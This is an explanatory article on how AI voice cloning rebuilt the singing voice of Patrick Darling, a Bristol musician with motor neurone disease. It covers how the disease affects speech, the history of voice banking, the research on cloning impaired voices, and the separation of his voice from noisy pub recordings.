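# How AI recreated the singing voice of Patrick Darling, a musician with motor neurone disease

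## Motor neurone disease and how Patrick Darling lost his voice

On 11 February 2026 Patrick Darling, a 32-year-old musician from Bristol, performed a new song in London with two former bandmates, in front of nearly 1,000 people. Darling can say only a few words and can no longer sing. The audience heard an AI model of his singing voice, which he and a speech therapist had made from old recordings. ElevenLabs, which sells AI-generated speech and music, supplied the software, hosted the event and published its own account of the day, *When Humanity Meets Technology* (2026).

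Darling has motor neurone disease (MND), a group of incurable diseases that destroy the nerves controlling muscles. More than 5,000 people in the UK have it at any one time, according to *Guide for journalists* (2026), a briefing from the MND Association, the main British charity for the disease.

### What MND does to speech

Voluntary movement depends on two sets of nerve cells. Upper motor neurons run from the brain's motor cortex to the brainstem and spinal cord, where lower motor neurons begin and run to the muscles. According to the review *Motor Neuron Disease in a Dish*, losing upper motor neurons makes muscles stiff and movements slow and badly coordinated, though strength may last for a while, whereas losing lower motor neurons makes muscles weaken, twitch and waste away. The most common form of MND, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), destroys both kinds, and American sources use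 "ALS" for much the same thing as "MND". A rare form called primary lateral sclerosis (PLS) destroys only upper motor neurons.

Motor neurone disease can easily disrupt speech, because speaking requires many muscles to work together. Pasqualucci, Angeletti and colleagues (2025), in *Management of Dysarthria in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, count more than 100. The lungs push air up through the larynx, where the vocal folds vibrate and turn it into sound. The soft palate closes off the nose, and the tongue, lips and jaw shape the sound into vowels and consonants.

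MND can interfere at each of these points. Weak breathing muscles make the voice faint and force pauses in the middle of sentences. A stiff or weak larynx makes it strained, hoarse or breathy. If the soft palate no longer closes, air leaks through the nose and speech sounds nasal. When the tongue slows, consonants blur. Clinicians call the result dysarthria, which is slurred, weak or effortful speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. The order of failure varies between people. Navar Bingham, Norel and colleagues (2025), in *Listener effort measures clinically meaningful change of dysarthria in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, note that the separate parts of the system can decline at different rates, and that people find ways to compensate, which makes the pattern even harder to interpret.

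It is unclear how many people with MND lose intelligible speech altogether. The MND Association says that over 80% of people with MND have some change in their speech and that some lose it entirely. For ALS, Pasqualucci and colleagues report that 80–95% eventually lose the ability to communicate naturally. Navar Bingham and colleagues give the same range for people who develop any dysarthria, which is a much weaker claim. The safer reading is that at least four in five people with ALS develop a speech impairment, and that a large but less certain share of them become unable to make themselves understood.

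Whelan, Aldridge and colleagues (2025) write in *To Treat or Not to Treat* that speech may disappear within 18 months of the first symptoms, while Navar Bingham and colleagues cite an estimate of about 32 months for people whose ALS begins in the muscles of the mouth and throat. People whose disease begins in the limbs, as Darling's did, usually have longer. In the Navar Bingham study, three speech therapists rated, on a scale of 0 to 100, how hard they had to work to understand recordings of 105 people with ALS. The effort rose by 1.66 points a month where the disease had begun in the mouth and throat, and by 0.42 points a month where it had begun elsewhere. But much of that gap reflects people whose speech was not yet affected. Among participants who already had trouble with speech or swallowing when the study began, the rates were 1.52 and 0.98, and the difference was no longer statistically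 significant. When the disease begins elsewhere, speech problems start later, but they may not progress much more slowly once they do.

Speech exercises have not yet been shown to help. Whelan and colleagues searched for every study since 1979 that had tested speech training in people with ALS and found four that met their criteria, with between one and seven ALS patients each. They could not reliably conclude whether any of the treatments worked. They also report that people with ALS have ranked losing speech as the most distressing part of the disease, ahead of losing the ability to walk and knowing that it will kill them.

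The MND Association states that a third of people with MND die within a year of diagnosis and more than half within two years. Pasqualucci and colleagues give a longer survival time for ALS, with death usually coming three to five years after diagnosis. The Austrian data in *Demographic, clinical and genetic characteristics of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* fit the Association's figures better, because median survival was 36 months from the first symptoms and diagnosis often comes a year or more after those symptoms. According to MND New Zealand's *Basic facts about MND*, 5–10% of people survive ten years or more.

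### Why singing is harder than talking

Pitch is how high or low a note sounds, and it depends on how many times a second the vocal folds vibrate. Timbre is the quality that makes two voices sound different when they sing the same note at the same loudness. It arises because the vocal folds produce many frequencies at once. Folds vibrating 220 times a second (220 hertz, the A below middle C) also produce sound at 440, 660, 880 hertz and so on. The throat, mouth and nose strengthen some of these frequencies and damp others. The resulting mixture is personal because no two people have quite the same throat or the same habits of using it.

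Singing a melody takes much finer control of pitch than talking. A speaker's voice slides up and down all the time, and nobody notices if it lands a little lower than intended. Neighbouring notes in Western music differ in frequency by only about 6%, so the next note above 220 hertz is at 233, and a singer who drifts by 6 or 7 hertz is already halfway to the wrong note. To stay within that margin, singers must continuously make fine adjustments to the small muscles that stretch the vocal folds. They must also keep the air pressure from below steady, because a change in pressure shifts the pitch too.

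Singing also removes most of the ways to compensate for weak breath. In conversation, someone short of air can use shorter sentences or stop halfway through one. In a song, the tune determines where the singer can breathe, and a line in a slow ballad can last eight or ten seconds. Most of that time is spent on vowels, which the singer has to hold open and steady, whereas a spoken vowel lasts a fraction of a second.

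One of the treatments that Whelan and colleagues reviewed gives some idea of the physical work of singing. A team in Moscow gave seven people with ALS music-based therapy at home for an hour twice a week over six weeks. The sessions included breathing from the diaphragm, exercises for the soft palate, held vowels, vowels that glided upwards to raise the larynx, and then a song. The participants tolerated the programme well, but the team ran no statistical tests on the speech results, so the study is limited evidence of any benefit.

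The MND Association describes the voice in MND as strained, hoarse, low-pitched and monotone, with breath running out mid-phrase. Pasqualucci and colleagues note that people with ALS often remain intelligible in the early stages even though their voice quality has already changed. Singers therefore seem likely to lose the use of their voice for music well before they lose it for conversation, though none of these studies measured singing directly.

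### Talking through a device

Many people who lose their speech use a communication device, a computer or tablet that speaks what they type or select. They can use a touchscreen or keyboard or, if they can't use their hands, an eye tracker. The tracker's camera follows their gaze across an on-screen keyboard, and they select a letter by resting their eyes on it, typically for less than a second. The software suggests likely words to reduce typing. Text-to-speech software then reads the finished sentence aloud in a stock voice or, if they recorded themselves in time, a copy of their own.

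All of this is slow. English conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, while typing by eye rarely exceeds 20 and is often below 10. A 100-word story that takes 40 seconds to tell aloud takes at least five minutes to type, and more often ten or longer. In *How AI Gave Me My Voice Back*, published in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, a woman describes using a clone of her old voice. She liked it a good deal, but the conversation had often moved on by the time she had typed a thought. Parties were especially hard. Her wedding vows and speech went well because she had loaded them into the app beforehand.

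Singers face a further limitation because ordinary text-to-speech software reads lyrics aloud rather than singing them. It sets the pitch and timing of each syllable to suit a spoken sentence, and the user cannot specify a melody.

### Darling's music and his illness

Darling grew up in Derbyshire, moved to Bristol to study music and stayed. His day job was working on boats. He had made music since he was 14 and taught himself most of what he played. In *Artificial intelligence gave me my voice back*, the BBC reporter Bea Swallow lists his instruments as bass, acoustic and electric guitar, piano, melodica, mandolin and tenor banjo.

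In 2014 he answered a Facebook post from an Irish folk band that had just lost a founding member, and he played his first gig with them that April. The band, then called The Ceili, became The Ceili House Band in 2021, when only one original member remained. According to SXSW London's *Patrick Darling & The Ceili House Band w/ ElevenLabs* (2026), a festival listing, he sang and played banjo, guitar and melodica in nearly 400 performances. Over ten years that is almost forty a year, alongside a day job.

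The fullest account of his illness is the MND Association's *Meet Patrick* (2025), a profile based on an October 2024 interview. It gives only his first name, but its subject is certainly Darling, because the BBC's *Musician's failure to keep rhythm was sign of MND* includes several of the same remarks under his full name, along with photographs from the charity.

The first sign came in 2021, when Darling noticed that he couldn't tap his left foot as fast as his right. He ignored it for about a year. By April 2022 the foot was stiff and slow, and he was tripping often enough to injure himself. One night, holding a bunch of rope, he lost his balance and fell overboard. Darling describes the fall as one of several accidents, though the BBC presents it as the event that led to his diagnosis. He says he was diagnosed after eighteen months to two years of tests, including several MRI scans, nerve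 tests and two lumbar punctures, each of which ruled something else out. Meanwhile, the weakness spread up his left leg, then to his right leg, arms, hands and finally his voice.

Darling began performing seated in August 2023 and was diagnosed with motor neurone disease that December. He lost the ability to stand, and then the ability to play the banjo. At a show in April 2024, others had to carry him onto the stage, and by June 2024 he and the band had stopped working together.

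Darling was offstage for a little under two years before the London performance, though accounts of the gap are imprecise. The Star's *AI helps musician sing again after he lost voice to disease* (2026) says the diagnosis itself forced him to retire, which would make the gap 26 months, but he was still appearing onstage four months after the diagnosis. The gap was 22 months counting from the April show, or 20 counting from June.

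Sources also differ on his age at diagnosis. The MND Association and the BBC's earlier report give it as 30, while ElevenLabs and most of the coverage in February 2026 give it as 29. He was 32 in February 2026, so he could have been either age in December 2023, depending on his birthday.

The MND Association says Darling has primary lateral sclerosis (PLS), a rare form of MND, while ElevenLabs writes "Motor Neuron Disease/ALS". Neither organisation explains the difference. The company may be using the American name for the whole group of diseases, or his doctors may have changed the diagnosis since. PLS and ALS have very different outlooks. *Progression and life expectancy in primary lateral sclerosis* (Lester, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) followed 52 patients with PLS at an Oxford clinic and found a median survival of 23.1 years from the first symptoms, which meant a near-normal lifespan.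 But the study had started with 69 people diagnosed with PLS, and doctors later revised the diagnosis to ALS in 14 of them.

Darling's history fits PLS in some ways. His symptoms began in a leg, as they did for 79% of the Oxford patients, and had progressed for at least the two years that the criteria require before he was diagnosed. His rapid loss of speech fits less well. The Oxford patients lost an average of a third of a point a year on the 12-point part of a standard rating scale that covers speech, saliva and swallowing. Within five years of his first symptom, Darling went from singing in a working band to speaking a few words with difficulty, which probably lowered his score by around three points on the speech question alone. But an average is weak evidence about one man and doesn't justify second-guessing his doctors. Because his history partly fits PLS, the usual survival figures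 for MND may not apply to him.

Darling's most quoted words about losing his singing voice come from ElevenLabs' February 2026 event about its own product and the press material around it. He called singing his "biggest love" and told the audience, "It felt like I was losing an essential part of my identity." He said he had felt like "a lesser version of myself". In an interview sixteen months earlier, which had nothing to do with ElevenLabs, he said much the same about a longer list of losses: instruments, singing, boats, painting models, working as a barista and training as a barber. He had kept each of them up for as long as he could, and said, "I have grieved every one of them". The hardest part of the disease, he said, was losing so many of the things he associated with being himself. The emphasis on singing in particular comes mostly from 2026. Singing has no special place in the earlier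 list, and one version of the profile describes the guitar as his main focus.

In October 2024 Darling could still talk, but he no longer sounded as he used to, and he worried that strangers would think he was mentally slow because he spoke slowly. He said he was "thinking 100 times faster than I can speak". He still spent most of his time writing music. He composed on a laptop, using software he had bought with a grant from the charity, and passed the finished tablature to his guitarist, who played it for him. Vocal lines had to go to another singer, who would sing them in a different voice.

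## From voice banking to voice cloning, up to 2025

Long before Darling lost his speech, people with MND were recording their voices for later use on a communication device. Around 2010 this could mean reading well over a thousand sentences aloud while the voice was still healthy. By 2025 a few seconds of old audio could be enough to recreate a voice. This mattered most to people who hadn't planned ahead, because they could now use an interview or a home video instead.

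### Recording a voice in advance

In message banking, the simplest method, the person records whole phrases and a device plays them back later. The Royal College of Speech and Language Therapists (RCSLT), in its guidance *Voice banking*, gives "I love you", laughter and calls to pets as examples. The recordings keep the speaker's real intonation, and the method works in languages that voice banking software doesn't cover. But the device can only repeat what the person thought to record, so it is little help in answering an unexpected question.

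Voice banking gets around this by using the recordings to build a synthetic voice that can speak any sentence. Early services cut the recordings into fragments and rejoined them. ModelTalker, a free service from a children's hospital in Delaware, asked speakers for about 1,800 utterances, according to *Speech synthesis technologies for individuals with vocal disabilities* (Yamagishi, Veaux and colleagues, 2012). Its fragments were diphones, each running from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next. The word "cat" needs four: silence into k, k into a, a into t, and t into silence. Cutting in the middle of a sound puts the joins where the voice is steadiest and leaves the awkward transitions between sounds intact. But English has roughly 40 speech sounds, which makes up to 1,600 pairs, and the speaker had to record nearly all the pairs that occur in English.

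The results sounded flat, largely because people read long lists of sentences in an even, neutral tone, so every fragment carried that tone. The software could smooth the pitch across the joins, but it had no recordings of the person sounding annoyed or amused. CereProc, an Edinburgh company, got more natural speech from a method that chooses the best-fitting pieces from a large library of recordings, though at a relatively high price. One of its customers was the American film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his speech to cancer. He was pleased that his 2010 voice "knew exactly how I said 'I'". *Making my voice and owning its future* points out that Ebert was a special case, because his job had left hours of broadcast-quality recordings.

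Most people had to record their voices from scratch. Judge and Hayton's *Voice banking for individuals living with MND* (2022) reviewed a service in Sheffield that used ModelTalker, which by then required 1,600 sentences. Clients took 7 to 65 weeks to finish, with a mean of 20. Twenty weeks is a long time given how short survival with MND usually is, and one client deteriorated too quickly to finish. Other services required less recording. Acapela, the service that people with MND in England used most, asked for 350 phrases, and the RCSLT says recording may now take only an hour or two.

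Researchers in Edinburgh and Sheffield reduced the burden further with a method, based on hidden Markov models, that stores measurements of speech instead of recorded sounds. For each speech sound in each context, the model stores the average and spread of its length, pitch, breathiness and timbre. To speak a sentence, the software uses these statistics to calculate the most likely sequence of values, and a program called a vocoder generates audio from them.

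The advantage is that the measurements can start from other people. The researchers first built an "average voice" from many speakers and then shifted it towards the new one. In the standard technique, the software replaces the average value μ for a sound with Aμ + b, choosing A and b to fit the new speaker's recordings as closely as possible. Many sounds share the same A and b, so the software shifts sounds the person never recorded in the same way as similar sounds they did record. Yamagishi and colleagues said the method needed five to seven minutes of recordings.

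This kind of voice also sounded flat, but for a different reason. The most likely value is close to an average, and averaging removes the small irregularities and sudden rises in pitch that make speech sound lively. Even so, listeners came to prefer it once neural networks took over the statistical modelling. In *A large-scale comparison of two voice synthesis techniques* (2024), 831 adults judged voices built both ways from the banked speech of two people with ALS. They found the neural-network voices more natural and easier to understand than the joined fragments, and viewed them more positively. The voice made from moderately slurred speech was, surprisingly, easier to understand than the one made from mildly slurred speech, but with only two speakers, this could easily be due to other differences between them.

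### Repairing a voice recorded too late

All these methods work best before the illness affects the voice, and many people don't use them in time. Pasqualucci and colleagues recommend introducing communication aids when speech falls below 100 words a minute. That may be too late for voice banking, and the RCSLT wants therapists to accept referrals from people who have no difficulty speaking. In Sheffield, Judge and Hayton found no mention of voice banking in the notes of 36 out of 62 people with MND, even though the city had a dedicated service. Some of these people may have discussed it without anyone writing it down. It is also understandable if the subject never came up, since few people want to discuss losing their voice just after learning that they have a fatal disease.

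The Edinburgh group tried to help people whose speech had already deteriorated with "voice repair". Because their model stored length, pitch, breathiness and timbre separately, they could replace the damaged parts and keep the rest. If MND had made someone's timing erratic, they could take the timing from a healthy speaker. In an early case, they recorded five minutes of informal conversation with a man who had had MND for three years, and replaced parts of his voice model with parts of his brother's. His family liked the result, though Yamagishi and colleagues report no formal test.

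By 2015 the group had recorded more than 900 healthy "voice donors" from around the UK and Ireland, each reading about 400 sentences. That year, in *A Comparison of Manual and Automatic Voice Repair*, Veaux, Yamagishi and King tested two ways of repairing the voice of a 45-year-old Scottish man. They had recorded him for an hour just after his diagnosis, when his speech was still healthy, and for 15 minutes ten months later, when it was hoarse, monotonous and poorly articulated. To repair the later voice manually, a speech therapist picked a donor and used sliders to set how much of the donor's voice to mix in. In the automatic version, software measured how far each part of the man's voice was from the donor's. If the gap was larger than is normal among healthy speakers of the same sex, age and accent, the software treated it as a sign of disease and moved that part towards the donor's voice.

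Forty listeners wrote down what they heard, and they made significantly fewer mistakes with both repaired voices than with the unrepaired one. Listeners also compared each version with a synthetic voice built from recordings of the man's healthy speech. They rated the repaired voices closer to it than the donors' voices, so some of his identity had survived. The manual repair scored slightly higher on likeness. Veaux and colleagues call that difference non-significant, although their p-value of about 0.01 would usually count as significant. The study covers one man, but it is better designed than most later work on the problem because the researchers knew what his healthy speech had sounded like.

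### How a voice clone works

Voice cloning also starts from other people's voices, but uses a far larger model. In 2018 Project Revoice, a charity-backed scheme funded through the Ice Bucket Challenge, still expected to need two to three hours of recordings for each clone, according to MND NSW's *New voice banking initiative announced by Project Revoice*. The following year Google and its sister company DeepMind recreated the voice of Tim Shaw, a former American football player with ALS. They took a neural network trained on many speakers and trained it further on interviews Shaw had given during his career. This was a research project for a team of engineers, but by 2024 people with no technical background could do something similar on a website.

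Designs vary, and ElevenLabs hasn't published its own, but open systems give a good idea of the process. First, engineers train a model on an enormous amount of speech with matching text. F5-TTS, a freely available model, learned from 100,000 hours of speech. The model learns what speakers of a language have in common, such as how letters map to sounds, where people pause, and how pitch tends to fall at the end of a statement. The person with MND doesn't have to supply recordings for this stage.

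They still have to supply a short sample of their voice, which the software converts into numbers, often a list of perhaps a few hundred called a speaker embedding. Engineers train the network that produces it to give similar lists for clips of the same person and dissimilar lists for clips of different people. They usually measure the similarity of two lists a and b by the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Researchers also use this score to check how closely a finished clone resembles its source.

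Some systems keep a more detailed record of the sample. *A Multilingual Framework for Dysarthria* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that converts the clip into a sequence of codes, each representing a small piece of sound. A language model receives these codes and the new text, then predicts the codes that should come next, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. A decoder turns the predicted codes into audio.

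F5-TTS starts from random noise instead and cleans it up step by step. During training, engineers hide a stretch of a recording and mix it with noise: x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁, where x₀ is pure noise, x₁ is the real speech, and t runs from 0 to 1. The network receives the rest of the recording and the full transcript, and learns to predict the direction from the noisy mixture back to the speech. To clone a voice, the user supplies a sample, its transcript and a new sentence. The model treats the new sentence as the transcript of a hidden stretch and fills that stretch with speech that would fit the same recording.

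Engineers call this "zero-shot" cloning because the model doesn't change. If longer recordings exist, engineers can also train the model further on that speaker, as Google did with Shaw. A few seconds of audio can convey timbre and accent fairly well, but not how someone tells a joke or asks a question. Further training might capture such habits. *Voice Reconstruction through Large-Scale TTS Models* (Székely, Mihajlik and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for people who use communication devices, and notes that the result depends on what caused the speech loss as well as on which recordings survive.

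### Cloning speech that is already impaired

A voice clone can reproduce slurring caused by the disease along with the speaker's natural voice. A slur can be as regular in the sample as an accent, and nothing in the recording identifies it as a symptom. Speaker embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a voice, also mix the two. Researchers have used them to detect voice disorders, which would be impossible if they captured only who was speaking.

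Ian Barry, an Australian television director, has primary lateral sclerosis, the diagnosis that the MND Association gives for Darling. His speech began to slur in 2008, but nobody raised voice banking with him until 2024. He then recorded 50 set phrases and some of his own, and the software produced a slow, blurred voice. In Barry and El-Wahsh (2025), *Banking on My Voice*, which he wrote with his speech therapist, he says that listening to it deepened his sense of loss.

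Experiments from 2025 show that the copying is less predictable than Barry's experience suggests. In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) ran recordings of eight people with ALS or cerebral palsy, and seven people without a speech disorder, through ElevenLabs' software. In the main test, the software took speech rather than text as input and reproduced it in a stock voice of the same gender, so this was not ordinary voice cloning, despite the paper's title. A speech therapist then judged 20 sets of ten clips and correctly identified every set that contained dysarthria.

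So the impairment remained after a complete change of voice. But speech-to-speech conversion takes its timing and articulation from the input recording, so this result doesn't show what happens when the software starts from text. The study also had only one rater, a co-author. According to the abstract, the therapist mistook 30% of the synthetic samples for real ones, but that is 6 out of all 20 sets. Only 15 were synthetic, so the correct figure is 40%.

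Anuprabha, Gurugubelli and Vuppala (2025), in *Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis*, did start from text, using F5-TTS to clone the voices of people from the same collection of recordings. They had speech-recognition software transcribe both the originals and the clones. The two were about equally clear for people with mild dysarthria, but the clones were clearer for people with moderate or severe dysarthria. As severity increased, the clones' similarity scores held steady, but their rhythm and intonation moved further from the originals.

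This is probably because the model learned from huge amounts of ordinary speech and reverts to it when a sample is too unusual. Anuprabha and colleagues found another sign of this when they used the clones to help train a speech recogniser. Errors on mild dysarthria fell from 53% to 37%, but errors on moderate and severe dysarthria rose from 88–89% to 94%. This suggests that the clones of severely affected speakers lacked the features the recogniser needed to learn. However, there was only one test speaker at each level, so the exact figures are unreliable.

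The user wants a clear version of their own voice, which is harder to produce than a voice that drifts towards ordinary speech. Sanchez and King (2025), in *Can we reconstruct a dysarthric voice*, tried to create one with Parler TTS, a model that generates a voice from a written description. They trained it further on about 23 hours of speech from 22 people with ALS or cerebral palsy, and a matching 23 hours from 22 audiobook readers. Each description included a name for the speaker and a phrase for clarity, ranging from "extremely good intelligibility" to "extremely poor intelligibility". If the model learned to treat these as separate controls, the researchers could name a person with poor speech and request extremely good intelligibility.

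It didn't work reliably. Sanchez and King generated 2,500 sentences for each of six speakers at each level of clarity they tested. Speech-recognition software got roughly 20–25% of the words wrong whichever level they requested, even for the audiobook readers. Likeness to the speaker hardly changed either. When they listened to the output, they found that identity and clarity varied from one sentence to the next under the same description. Some sentences sounded like the right person speaking more clearly, but none matched a healthy voice. They think the model can do the task but that a written description gives too little control over it. That seems plausible, since the original model learned from general descriptions of speakers, not individual names. But occasional successes aren't much use to someone who needs the same voice every day.

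A larger study from the same university suggests that newer models have the same problem. *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (Sanchez, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 cloning systems on 193 people with speech disorders, 17 of whom had ALS. It included only systems that anyone can download, which excluded ElevenLabs. Listeners heard four clips at a time and picked the best and the worst. One group of 46 judged only how easy the speech was to understand, and another group of 47 judged how well each clip matched how they imagined the person had sounded before the illness.

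The rankings were very different. OpenVoice, for example, came third for clarity and last for reconstruction because it produced clear speech in what sounded like somebody else's voice. Among the 44 people whose speech was hardest to recognise, all 17 systems were clearer than the original recordings, but only two scored higher than them for reconstruction. The listeners had never heard the healthy voices, so the reconstruction ranking is partly guesswork. Still, it supports the same conclusion as the 2025 experiments, that someone whose speech is already badly affected is much more likely to get a good clone from an old recording than from a new one.

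### Cloning from old recordings

Jules Rodriguez, who lives in Miami, was diagnosed with ALS in 2020. His speech deteriorated, and he lost the rest of it in 2023 after a tracheostomy, an operation that places a breathing tube in the windpipe. He and his wife, Maria Fernandez, used ElevenLabs' software to clone his voice from old recordings, and he now speaks through the clone by typing with his eyes. In 2024 he told MIT Technology Review that hearing his voice again had lifted his spirits.

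Sarah Ezekiel, an artist from London, developed MND in 2000, when she was 34 and pregnant with her second child. She soon lost her speech and used a stock synthetic voice for the next 25 years, so her children grew up without knowing what she had sounded like. In 2025 Smartbox, a Bristol company that makes communication devices, asked her for an hour of audio. She could find only eight seconds, on a VHS tape from the 1990s, with a television playing in the background. Smartbox used ElevenLabs' technology to isolate her voice and rebuild it, including her London accent and slight lisp.

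Eight seconds of conversation at normal speed holds about 20 words, too few to include every English speech sound, let alone how Ezekiel sounded when she was angry or excited. The model must therefore have filled in much of her voice from what it had learned from other people. The clone's accuracy is hard to check because the people who knew her old voice were comparing the clone with memories at least two decades old. Her lisp was part of her healthy voice, but a program designed to repair speech might well have removed it.

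Barry's second attempt also went much better than his first. In 2025 his therapist introduced him to ElevenLabs, which he could use for free because of his diagnosis. He cloned his voice from a short interview recorded before he became ill. That May he used the clone to deliver an eight-minute statement to a parliamentary inquiry about a land dispute. He could write long sentences and difficult words without worrying about pronouncing them. He also noticed that people interrupted the synthetic voice less than they had interrupted his own.

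These cases show that a convincing clone can be made from old and even very poor recordings, but not how often this works. People whose clones turned out badly are unlikely to appear in the news or write a paper about it.

### Whether people use and value a voice like their own

The research on users is thin, and most of it predates modern cloning. For *Voice banking in MND*, Cave and Bloch (2021) interviewed 12 people with MND and nine of their relatives in 2018 and 2019. Nine of the 12 had decided to bank their voices, mainly because they hoped to preserve their identity. The other three doubted that a synthetic voice could do that. All 12 could still talk, and few knew much about how they would use the voice on a device, so the interviews show what people expected from voice banking but very little about its benefits. Cave also led the MND Association's voice banking project, which the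 paper discloses.

Judge and Hayton reviewed 62 people with MND, 15 of whom had completed a synthetic voice. Six of those were using it on a communication device, and the other nine could still speak well enough not to need it. Another 16 people used a device with a stock voice, including some whose speech was already poor when they were referred and some who had started before the service existed.

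Seven of the 15 returned a questionnaire, and all seven said they would do it again. One called the voice "smashing", while another found it "a bit electronic". This is encouraging, but people willing to record 1,600 sentences probably care about their voices more than most, and the service itself asked the questions.

Neither study compares a personal voice with a good stock voice, so neither shows whether the resemblance matters. The RCSLT found no research on the value of a personal synthetic voice in everyday communication, and no figures comparing one with a standard voice. Researchers could collect good evidence without much difficulty by putting both voices on people's devices and recording which one they chose, with whom, and for how long. In August 2024, Australian researchers registered a study of how acceptable people with MND find voice banking and how much they use it, according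 to ANZCTR's *Investigating Acceptability and Usage of Voice Banking* (2024), a trial registry entry.

Relatives may also care more about the voice's resemblance than the person using it does. Cave and Bloch mention filmed interviews with two users of banked voices that suggested this, though two people are far too few to draw a conclusion from. The possibility matters when judging the published cases because their emotional scenes often involve a family hearing the voice for the first time. A strong reaction that day is weak evidence that the person will want to use the voice a year later.

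According to the RCSLT, some people use their banked voice only with particular people or in particular situations, and a generic one the rest of the time. Others record themselves while their speech is healthy, but dislike the result and never use it. Some are content with a banked voice that has dysarthria, so a therapist can't assume that a clearer voice is always better.

Nor does a clone make typing any faster. Barry was delighted with his new voice and still called the keyboard an "often-frustrating barrier".

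People who still have some speech may not need to type. In the system that Raghu and colleagues describe, the person talks, software trained on dysarthric speech transcribes the words, and a clone of their earlier voice reads them out. The transcription got about 14% of words wrong, enough to change the meaning of a sentence. The system can't help someone like Rodriguez, who has no speech left to transcribe.

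Tone of voice is harder to fix. *17 Ways to Say Yes* (Pullin and Hennig, 2015) quotes a man with ALS who wanted his device to let him sound "sarcastic or sincere", among many other things. Barry found that his clone kept some of the emotion of the original interview but not the full nuance of living speech. A healthy speaker adjusts pitch, timing and loudness on every word without thinking, whereas someone using a clone types the words and leaves most of those choices to the software.

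## How Darling's voice was rebuilt from old recordings

Darling tried voice banking on a speech therapist's advice, but by then the disease had changed his speech. He told the London audience in February 2026 that it had felt like saving "the wrong voice", MIT Technology Review reported. A clone of that speech might well have come out slurred, as Ian Barry's first synthetic voice did. Darling needed recordings from before the change. He had good enough recordings of himself talking, but very little singing that a voice cloning program could use directly.

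### The speaking voice

Another speech therapist, Richard Cave, worked with Darling to clone his speaking voice from older recordings. Cave is a researcher at University College London and wrote the interview study on voice banking with Bloch. He also advises the RCSLT on voice banking and consults for ElevenLabs, whose software he used, according to the company's profile *Richard Cave, PhD*. ElevenLabs elsewhere calls him a member of its partnerships team. He isn't a neutral judge of the software because of these ties, though he knows the field very well.

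The Star dates the clone of Darling's speaking voice to 2025. By October of that year, ElevenLabs offered people with MND two kinds of voice clone for free, according to the MND Association's comparison chart *Voice banking services* (2025). An "instant" clone needed 30 seconds of speech. A "professional" clone needed at least ten minutes, which could come from up to 100 files, including voicemails, WhatsApp messages and videos.

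For Darling, being able to use old recordings mattered more than how many minutes of audio a service required. Acapela had cut its minimum to 50 phrases and Apple's Personal Voice required 150, but a person has to read those aloud in whatever voice they have left. SpeakUnique, which grew out of the Edinburgh work on voice repair, was the other service on the chart that accepted existing audio, and it required only two minutes. It also offered voice repair for £250, or free with the charity's funding. ElevenLabs voices need an internet connection, except for phrases the user has already downloaded.

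Darling was very happy with the result. He told the London audience that it sounded exactly as he had before and that nobody would be able to tell the difference.

A good speaking clone doesn't provide a singing voice, though. It can't take a melody as input, and it lacks information about how the person sings. People use a wider range of pitch when they sing, and often change the shape of the throat to reach high notes. Some singers have a vibrato, a regular wavering of pitch that never appears in their speech. A model trained only on Darling's speech could reproduce some of his timbre, but it would have to estimate the rest from other singers.

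### Phone videos and kitchen recordings

Darling had performed nearly 400 times, but he said he had no high-quality recordings of himself singing. He and Cave used phone videos that people had shot in noisy pubs, plus a few recordings of Darling singing in his kitchen. The software normally needs about ten minutes of clear audio, according to MIT Technology Review. That matches the minimum for a professional clone.

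*Returning the Voice of a Singer with ALS*, by AudioShake, whose software cleaned up the recordings, describes them slightly differently, as band tracks and phone videos with background noise throughout. The two descriptions are consistent if the band tracks came from the gigs. Neither gives a total length. ElevenLabs adds that the recordings were made before Darling's diagnosis in December 2023.

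A phone usually makes a poor recording of a singer in a pub. The microphone is usually several metres away, so it also picks up the band, the conversation at the next table and the echo of the room. Many phones adjust the recording level automatically, so a loud chord can make the voice quieter. The phone then compresses the file by removing detail that listeners are unlikely to miss.

Background instruments and echo matter more for cloning than for watching the video later. People can easily ignore a fiddle to follow a voice, but a model isn't instructed to do this in training. If every sample of Darling's voice has an echo, the echo may become part of the clone. AudioShake sells audio cleaning, but it is right to warn on its page that even the best cloning technology won't give good results without clean audio.

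### Separating the voice from the band

Cave came to AudioShake through Bridging Voice, an organisation that helps people with ALS communicate. In an earlier joint announcement, AudioShake describes software that splits a file into separate tracks for speech, noise, music and individual voices. Cave says in the announcement that the software reduced hours of manual editing to minutes.

The task is called source separation, and it's hard because sounds add together. Let v(t) be the signal that Darling's voice produces at the microphone at time t, and b(t) the signal from everything else. The phone records only the sum:

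x(t) = v(t) + b(t)

The software has to work out v from x, which is impossible using only a single instant. If the sum is 4, the voice could be 3 and the band 1, or the voice could be 10 and the band −6. The software therefore has to use information about how voices and instruments behave over time, which is easier after splitting the sound into frequencies.

To do this, a program cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each one. A typical slice is 2,048 samples long, or about 46 milliseconds at the standard rate of 44,100 samples a second. The measurements form a grid, with time running across and frequency up. Each cell covers about 21.5 hertz. If a new slice starts every 512 samples, a three-minute song has about 16 million cells.

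Different sounds make different patterns on the grid. A held note appears as thin horizontal lines, one at the note's pitch and others at multiples of it, and the lines bend when the singer's pitch moves. A plucked guitar string starts abruptly and fades. Crowd noise spreads thinly across the whole grid. In many cells, one source is much stronger than the others.

The classic method gives each cell a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, for the share of the sound that belongs to the voice. If |V| is the strength of the voice in that cell and |B| the strength of the band, the mask is

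M = |V| / (|V| + |B|)

Suppose that in one cell the voice has strength 3, the band has strength 1, and their waves are in phase, meaning they rise and fall together. The mixture then has strength 4. The mask is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and multiplying the mixture by it gives 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is exactly the voice.

The mask isn't always accurate. If the two waves are exactly out of phase, they partly cancel and the mixture has strength 3 − 1 = 2. The same mask now gives 1.5, half the voice's actual strength. To recover the voice, the software would have to multiply the cell by 1.5, which no mask between 0 and 1 can do. Some newer systems avoid this problem by also correcting the phase, or by estimating the sound wave directly. AudioShake doesn't say which method it used for Darling.

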